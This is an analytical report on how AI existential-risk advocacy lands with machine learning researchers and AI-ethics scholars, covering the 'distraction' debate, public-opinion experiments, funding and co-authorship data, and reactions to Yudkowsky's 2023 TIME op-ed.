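Researchers who agreed that AI safety was a serious problem seldom did anything about it. Hobbhahn attributes this largely to the demands of an academic career. Doctoral students needed publications and citations, and they knew that other academics often saw AI safety as too abstract or "not serious". He writes that dropping their current research to take up alignment was not a reasonable proposition from their point of view. He had more success suggesting research close to what they already did. Someone who trained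 systems with rewards, for example, might study how to design the rewards. Some people instead described their existing work as safety research, which Hobbhahn admits he has done himself.

Gates also found interviewees reluctant to work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded response on the question, 30 said no and 13 were potentially interested. Those who declined said they had other priorities, were not at the forefront of such research, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so asking everyone would probably have produced more refusals.

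Twelve researchers later said that their interview with Gates had led them to do something new at work. During the interview, all 12 had either said they weren't interested in alignment research or given no answer. None of the 13 who had expressed interest reported any new action. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an advocate can't tell much about the effect of a conversation from whether the researcher volunteers at the end of it.

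### Prizes for persuasive arguments

In 2022 some advocates offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety was important, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. Entrants could submit paragraphs or "one-liners" of up to 25 words. The organisers gave the example "Inventing machines that are smarter than us is playing with fire." They barred misleading arguments and planned to test the entries on each audience.

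The recorded objections came from within the AI safety community. A LessWrong user complained that the contest rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true, and paid only for arguments on one side. Defenders answered that the contest was public relations rather than an internal debate about whether the risk was real, and that every movement works on its slogans. LessWrong's staff moved the announcement off the front page because their rules favour explaining over persuading.

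Several critics suggested changes. One wanted to pay for the best arguments against AI risk as well, and thought sceptics might be more impressed by a community that had done so. Someone replied that it made no sense to fund rhetoric for the other side. Another proposal was to test whether readers of an entry could answer questions as someone worried about AI risk would. This would measure whether they had understood the argument, so an entry could pass without converting anyone.

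The organisers received more than 800 entries and published about a tenth of them after a review by volunteers and some fact-checking. When it announced the results, the Center for AI Safety warned that outreach could have negative effects, advised people doing it to know their audience, and asked anyone who wanted to use the arguments in public to get in touch first. No researcher seems to have reported being put off by the contest, though one who learned that strangers had competed for money to find the sentence most likely to sway them might well trust the next such sentence less.

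### Blame and calls to quit

Moral pressure, unlike a clumsy pitch, accuses the listener of doing harm. Its main targets are capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful. To accept the argument, they would have to accept that their own work endangers everyone, which gives them a reason to reject it that researchers in other fields don't have.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher in Boston, imagined an advocate who tells a capabilities researcher, "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse," and is told to go away. Byrnes thought this was worse than useless, because the researcher would later dismiss better arguments, believing they had already heard the case and found it stupid. He wanted advocates to treat capabilities researchers as future allies and win them over with good teaching. He also feared that a movement devoted to sabotaging enemies would attract the wrong people.

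Byrnes expected a backlash but gave no example of one. He did not think the request itself was wrong, and wrote that if he had a magic wand, he might wish for top AGI researchers to stop until safety research had made more progress. He also acknowledged that some reasonable people had engaged with all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10%. A capabilities researcher who shares their view is not knowingly risking everyone's life, and has good reason to resent being accused of it.

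Byrnes was responding to a LessWrong post that called for an organised effort to dissuade researchers at laboratories such as DeepMind. The poster had tried this with EleutherAI, a collective that builds and openly releases large language models. The poster argued for about an hour in the group's online chat that its work was bringing AGI closer. By the poster's account, the discussion was very polite, and some members conceded that they should not have published one piece of research, or that their interest in publishing exciting work was perhaps unhealthy. The poster did not know whether the conversation had any lasting effect.

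The poster noticed no backlash, but EleutherAI was an unusually easy audience because most of the people involved already agreed that AGI was dangerous. Byrnes thought this was probably why the conversation had gone well. Another commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's views, and thought that telling people at DeepMind they were speeding up the deaths of everyone on the planet would probably go badly. A third commenter had long opposed calls for bans because they would antagonise the industry, but changed sides after coming to expect AGI around 2030 instead of 2040. Advocates who expect AGI that soon may decide to risk a backlash.

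Some calls to quit appeal to the employees' own beliefs. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, Samin writes that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think having that company at the frontier is good for the world, though they would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He tells them they are mistaken. This dispute is among people who already worry about AI, and it can make them angry with one another without making anyone doubt the risk.

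Accounts from people under this kind of pressure are scarce and mixed. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that it was fine to try to convince people like them that their work was harmful and that they should quit. The employee thought their job reduced existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%. A co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, however, complained that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called them a sellout and a traitor merely for helping to start the company. Another member of the effective altruism community replied that the attack was unreasonable and did not represent the movement.

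The employee accepted a request to reconsider, and the founder objected to an insult. But both were already close enough to the AI safety community to argue with it at length on its forums. A laboratory engineer who has never taken extinction seriously and ignores a message asking them to resign would leave no similar record. Ben Goertzel published the hostile comments he received in 2010, but he had already rejected the argument for his own reasons.

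The pressure became more visible in September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI. They addressed their demands to executives, but employees had to walk past them to get to work. A hunger striker harms only themselves, which may make employees less defensive than an insult would, but employees may also see the strike as emotional blackmail. No survey appears to have compared employees' views before and after the strikes, so it is unclear which reaction was more common. Strikers can describe their conversations with employees, but they learn very little about the views of those who don't stop to talk.

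## AI-ethics researchers and the charge of distraction

AI ethics researchers already believed that AI could be dangerous. Before most people had heard of AI existential risk, they had shown that face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups, and that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Many of them saw warnings about extinction as competing for the attention, money and standing that this work needed. They argued that talk of a hypothetical catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already does.

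### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the pause letter

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others to write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about language models. They warned that larger models used more energy, picked up prejudices from their training text, and wrote so fluently that readers would assume the models understood what they wrote. Google's managers wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She left that December. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

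Existential risk played no part in that dispute. But in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its open letter asking for a six-month pause, which its authors did not welcome. Mitchell said in a Reuters article that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

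The authors gave their full answer in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions alone. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They accused the institute of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, and said the letter ignored three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce.

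They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because, in their view, such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. This objection is separate from the charge of distraction because it doesn't depend on public attention being limited.

The statement was a direct response to the letter, so outreach presumably provoked some of its authors' anger, but the beliefs behind that anger were older. In 2021 they had warned against inflated claims about language models, and in 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had complained in *Nature* that fears about future AI were diverting researchers from its present effects. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues.

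The publicity of 2023 may have changed the researchers' standing more than their opinions. The statement expressed dismay at how many computing professionals had signed the letter and at its favourable press coverage. Journalists then asked prominent signatories of extinction warnings about the harms that ethics researchers studied, and the signatories ranked those harms lower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes two of them. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, about the risks Gebru had described, he called machines that overtake people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Both answers follow easily if extinction is a real possibility, but someone who had lost her job after writing about bias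 could still hear them as a dismissal of her work.

### Suspicion of the people giving the warnings

The complaint soon spread beyond one paper. Machine learning researchers, including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter, made a similar case in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*. In June 2023, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

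Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had defended the study of AI risk in the New York Times, replied to the editorial with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the machines*. They argued that the editors had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If people stop discussing a danger that turns out to be real, they may lose everything, whereas needless discussion wastes some time and newsprint. This argument works only if the danger is likely enough to be worth considering. The editors seem not to have thought it was, since their editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, ended by contrasting existential risks with "actual risks".

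In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL stands for the overlapping movements of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Silva's summary, these movements inherited the eugenicists' ideas about intelligence and promise paradise while warning of apocalypse, and the warning has spurred their members to try to build AGI first. Gebru and Torres say that the language of "safety" then helps AGI's builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, rather than a machine meant to do everything.

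Globaia points out in its notes on the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Even if the paper's history is right, it can't show whether an AI system would resist being switched off, since a prediction can be true even if the ideas behind it have bad origins. The history can explain why an ethics researcher would distrust the people making the prediction. The paper's recommendation is also closer to the views of some people it criticizes than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky, a central figure among the Rationalists, doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence either.

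Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender made a shorter version of the case in Scientific American, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care as harms. They said that "AI doomers" relied on "junk science" from company laboratories, such as a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. They also said that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims because it would not disclose its training data. They wanted policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed work about people whom AI had already hurt. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they criticize AI hype in general and treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of it.

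Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, with no understanding and no ability to reason. Much of their case against existential risk depends on that description, because a system that can't reason couldn't outwit people. That part of their case weakens as the systems become more capable, but their case about wrongful arrests does not, because a faulty match can put an innocent person in jail however advanced the software is.

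### The argument premise by premise

The charge of distraction combines four claims:

1. People and institutions can attend to only so much at once.
2. Talk of existential risk takes some of that attention away from harms AI already does.
3. Regulators, funders and researchers therefore do less about those harms.
4. AI companies gain from the change of subject.

Few people dispute that attention is limited. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, added that people take cues from one another about what to notice, so a whole society can fixate on one subject. They worried more about distraction from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change than from biased algorithms. But which subject loses attention depends on what the new coverage replaces. If a newspaper that prints ten articles a week about AI, all on present harms, adds four on extinction,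 it loses four of the original ten only if the editor keeps the total at ten. The editor could instead take the space from the sports pages, and readers drawn in by the extinction stories might read the others too. A parliamentary committee with a fixed number of days for AI hearings is more like a newspaper that keeps its total at ten.

Researchers have to observe the public, legislators, funders and scholars separately to find out whether existential risk displaces other AI issues. Less attention to an issue would not always mean less action on it. A court can hear a discrimination case while newspapers focus on existential risk, and a foundation may keep funding a cause after the public loses interest.

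Companies may benefit when warnings about extinction change the subject, and some critics call the warnings marketing. But companies have also used the distraction argument. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction by a superintelligence "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation crowd out "proximate challenges". If a commercial motive discredits the warnings, it also discredits these objections, but it doesn't settle whether either is true.

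Even if all four claims are correct, the warnings could still be justified, because a real danger can be worth the distraction. Many people who make the charge think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible or unknowable, and many who reject it think the chance is substantial. The two groups could therefore agree on all the facts about attention and still disagree about whether people should talk less about extinction.

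### Three experiments on public concern

The most direct test of displacement concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered all 69 hypotheses and let no one take part twice.

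The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

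Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and benefits ("capability"), how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

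| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
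| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the changes for immediate risks should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval for that experiment, calculated from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. That is hard to reconcile with a drop as big as the one in the second experiment, though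 a small drop remains possible.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which suggests that some did not take human extinction literally.

The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers dismiss bias or job losses. But participants rated the harms right after a single reading and could give every harm a high score, whereas a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. The experiments also didn't examine relations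 between scholars, and an ethics researcher's resentment of the AI safety community doesn't depend on what the public thinks.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distraction in individual opinion and among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. Others still make the charge. In September 2026, after a new round of warnings from AI companies, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius told Kokal, in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight*, that the companies did not want to talk about many risks, "maybe in favor of these catastrophic risks". She named surveillance, exploited labour and environmental damage, and also said the risk of catastrophe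 might grow as systems advance.

### Laws, grants and search traffic

Evidence about institutions is weaker because we can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of publicity about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including the provisions that each camp valued.

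Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the charge of distraction better. Of its four round tables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Critics could reasonably object to the ratio, but without the fear of catastrophe there might have been no summit, and so no round table on fairness. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, so at least some legislators had accepted the ethics researchers' argument.

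Silva finds a similar imbalance in the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. These commit a company to act when a model can help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most have no equivalent trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover discrimination. This doesn't show that more of the companies would have written commitments about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

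The ethics organisations did not suffer the sudden drop in funding that a strong version of the distraction charge would predict. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so a slower loss is still possible, and interest in every kind of AI issue had risen since ChatGPT.

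Search traffic doesn't fit the charge well either. A writer who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp fitted a statistical model to Google searches from January 2022 onwards. The writer estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk increased searches for Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, and reduced searches for copyright by 0.3 and for AI ethics by 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the writer admitted that the model probably left out other causes. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the warnings, also gained Twitter followers faster around the time existential risk was in the news. Journalists who cover a frightening claim often look for someone to dispute it, so the coverage may have helped the people who objected to it most.

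### Who works with whom

Safety and ethics researchers can be divided even when the public worries about both sets of issues. To measure this divide, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then mapped who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

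The top 1% of authors by number of connections lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship routes between the camps. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence comes from a general feature of co-authorship, which is that a few prolific people link everyone else. The camps also overlap more than readers might infer from the headline number, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that matched both sets of keywords.

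A lack of joint papers doesn't show hostility either. Differences in training could explain it, since examining the inside of a neural network takes different skills from studying how a welfare office uses software. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020 and their main results combine all the years, so the results can't show whether the publicity of 2023 pushed the camps apart. They also count work on robustness and explanation as safety research, so many of the safety researchers in their data may have no interest in extinction.

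Silva used a narrower definition of safety and had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5%, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed fairly steady, at 6.0% in 2025. At the machine learning and language-processing conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. Ethics research as a whole kept pace with the field, but safety research overtook it. Researchers can resent that loss of relative standing even when their own work is growing.

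Silva's figures also cast some doubt on the idea that fear of catastrophe has taken over research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most of the rest were about how models work internally, how to make them misbehave, or how to train them to behave better. Much of what companies and nonprofits publish doesn't appear in conference papers, so 28 understates the total effort.

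Safety abstracts also mentioned harm to people or social groups less often than ethics abstracts did (about 11% compared with 78%), and none named Black communities. Part of this difference follows from Silva's definitions, which usually classify social bias in language models as an ethics topic. To get around this, Silva coded the vocabulary of each abstract separately and found that three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, although the filters are safety measures.

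### Attempts at common ground

Some people on the safety side answered the charge by denying that the field had to choose between addressing current harms and preventing future ones. In August 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article by the doctoral students Brauner and Chan, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Technical work gives this some support. Ethics researchers want people to be able to see why a system refused them a loan, and safety researchers want to see whether a system is pursuing a hidden goal, so both need ways to look inside AI systems. Both also want outsiders to be able to inspect the companies, and the DAIR statement had endorsed several of the pause letter's proposals while rejecting the letter itself.

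The two camps have sometimes benefited from each other without cooperating. Narayanan cited the Biden order as an example and noted that the camps were generally unwilling to work together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to overcome this reluctance with a conference for both. Roytburg and Miller praise the conference but observe that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They propose joint tracks that would require technical and social scientists to write together, and shared tests of whether a model both resists misuse and treats different groups fairly.

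Each side has reasons to be wary of such a merger. Some engineers find the ethics researchers' demands for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system. Yudkowsky has made the charge of distraction in reverse, complaining that smaller modern issues "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Silva fears that safety researchers would absorb research on race "on safety's existing terms", keeping their own methods and definition of catastrophe. So far few safety researchers have gone to the ethics researchers' conferences to discuss a merger. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, 63 appeared there.

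## The TIME op-ed on airstrikes and the effect of extreme messages

The pause letter that angered Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors was the first of three public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023. Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME followed a week later and went much further. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. People who think extreme messages damage a cause can cite the op-ed, but the signatures that came two months after it can be cited for the opposite view.

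### Three warnings in ten weeks

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue. The letter is dated 22 March, but Yudkowsky described it on 29 March as published that day. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* also gives 29 March as the day Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, co-signed. The letter had 1,125 signatures when Business Insider reported on Yudkowsky's response, and later passed 30,000.

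Yudkowsky responded to the letter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March. He respected the letter's signatories but had not signed it himself, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. The op-ed soon came up at a White House press briefing.

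On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The center listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was kept short to make this easier. It included no call for a pause or a law, so Altman and Hassabis could sign it without agreeing to stop anything.

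### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.

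Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce the ban. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

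The strike would therefore happen only if countries had agreed to a ban and another country then started building a cluster in defiance of it, and a government's armed forces would carry it out. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would close by law, rather than bomb, the data centres that American companies already ran. But he did propose using force against countries that had never accepted the ban. Two days later he conceded that this was extraordinary, because most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them.

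In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he added that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, diplomats would first tell the country to shut it down, and a conventional missile would follow only if they failed.

### "Bombing datacenters"

Critics reduced all this to a few words. Some said Yudkowsky was calling for violence, and others said he wanted to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. Futurism wrote that his solution was to shut AI down "by any means necessary", which covers far more than an airstrike under a treaty.

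Yudkowsky answered on Twitter on 30 and 31 March. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and said he had been frank about the downsides of his proposal so that honest opponents could say they were too great. He distinguished lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, from the unlawful force that most people mean by "violence". He also denied having proposed a nuclear attack. He said the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other country, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

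"Bombing" is fair shorthand for an airstrike, although Yudkowsky is right that he never wrote "bombing datacenters" and that the phrase omits the treaty. "Nuking" is wrong, but a reader could have come to that interpretation in good faith, because Yudkowsky also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He thought nobody would misread the op-ed unless someone had lied to them about it first. The LessWrong user who reposted his replies in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* doubted this, because some LessWrong members seemed to have misread it on their own.

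Yudkowsky was still disputing the phrase in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and some people argued that belief in extinction must lead to such attacks. He replied that violence by individuals would not even work, because if one executive or company disappeared, the others would buy the same chips and carry on. He said only a ban that applied everywhere could help. He blamed the false quotations on some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They would probably have opposed him whatever he had written, so their use of the op-ed is poor evidence that it turned neutral researchers against AI safety.

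### Objections to the plan, the tone and the forecast

Some prominent researchers rejected even the six-month pause. Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, called the pause a terrible idea. In April 2023, he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it in an online discussion, where LeCun said that governments should regulate products rather than research. An objection to a six-month halt in research applies more strongly to a thirty-year one, but Ng and LeCun could have made it without having read about airstrikes.

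Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher at EleutherAI, made a more technical case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that alignment research is almost inseparable from work that makes AI more capable, so it might not flourish if that work stopped. She thought alignment research before GPT-3 in 2020 had been pretty bad because researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. Someone who expects the next few systems to be harmless has good reason to want to study them, but Yudkowsky thought a laboratory could cross a fatal threshold without noticing.

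The call for airstrikes drew separate objections, including from people who took existential risk seriously. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* thought Israel had made the right decision, but pointed out that the attack was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. Another commenter, in the forum's discussion of the op-ed, wrote that it was time to take warnings about "naive utilitarianism" seriously, now that a prominent member was calling for pre-emptive strikes even against nuclear powers. The commenter used the term to mean doing crazy-sounding things because a calculation of the benefits seems to favour them.

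Tone is harder to separate from content. Yudkowsky told readers several times that everyone would die, and he quoted an email from his partner about a child's first lost tooth. But a calm article that recommended risking nuclear war would also have alarmed people. One LessWrong user thought Yudkowsky had not advocated violence but had come fairly close to the line. The user had heard that an AI company considered Yudkowsky a lunatic, and feared that if it was a major company, he "might have just ruined humanity's future". The user was predicting how companies would react, and offered no evidence that any had.

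Others thought the bluntness made him more credible. In the LessWrong comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one person reported that many users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suspected the pause letter of being a ploy by companies that were losing the race. It would be harder to suspect that of a demand to shut down every company, including the ones that were behind. The same person had noticed a significant change over the previous few weeks in what people felt able to discuss, so the change began before the op-ed.

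People often disagreed about how likely catastrophe was. A LessWrong commenter who put the risk of ruin at about 1% wrote that at such odds nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged", while at 50% or more everyone would want to destroy the machines. He also feared that restrictions would delay medical advances and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Someone accepted the 1% figure for the sake of argument but replied that it was enough to justify decades of safety research, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The commenter said that he needed to be convinced the risk was closer to 50%.

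### Why researchers signed the pause letter

Signing the pause letter did not mean sharing the fear of extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people. Most were among the first hundred signatories with public addresses or were early signatories connected to MIT. The pair received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The paper is not peer reviewed, and about three quarters of the people emailed did not contribute, but the interviewees read and approved what it attributes to them.

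Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and saw the letter as a way to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

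They described many dangers that AI ethics researchers also study, such as misinformation, lost jobs, badly paid data labellers and the power of a few companies. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, though he did not rule out that it might come. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, complained that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering practice. He said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not "just build a bridge and let the public try it". A few did share the institute's main fear. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, said that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to pursue it, while the LessWrong commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same number.

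Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, thought competition rather than malice drove the companies. Other signatories also declined to demonise them. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

Struckman and Kupiec collected these answers weeks after publication, when the letter had already drawn much criticism, so some signatories may have played down their agreement with it. The op-ed could have contributed if they did not want to be associated with airstrikes, but Struckman and Kupiec did not ask about it in these terms.

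### The radical flank effect

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's extreme members change support for its moderate ones. The effect can go either way, as Haines explains in *Radical Flank Effects*, and it depends on which goals, rhetoric and tactics an audience considers legitimate. The same op-ed might therefore seem reasonable on LessWrong and outrageous in a university computer science department.

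An extreme message can help more moderate proposals, usually by contrast. A researcher who has just read a demand to close every large GPU cluster may find a six-month pause modest. The message can also hurt those proposals by association, when the researcher assumes that everyone who worries about AI wants the same thing and concludes that a six-month pause is a first step towards airstrikes.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports a positive effect from two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether another group in the movement had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. When the other group used radical tactics,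 participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

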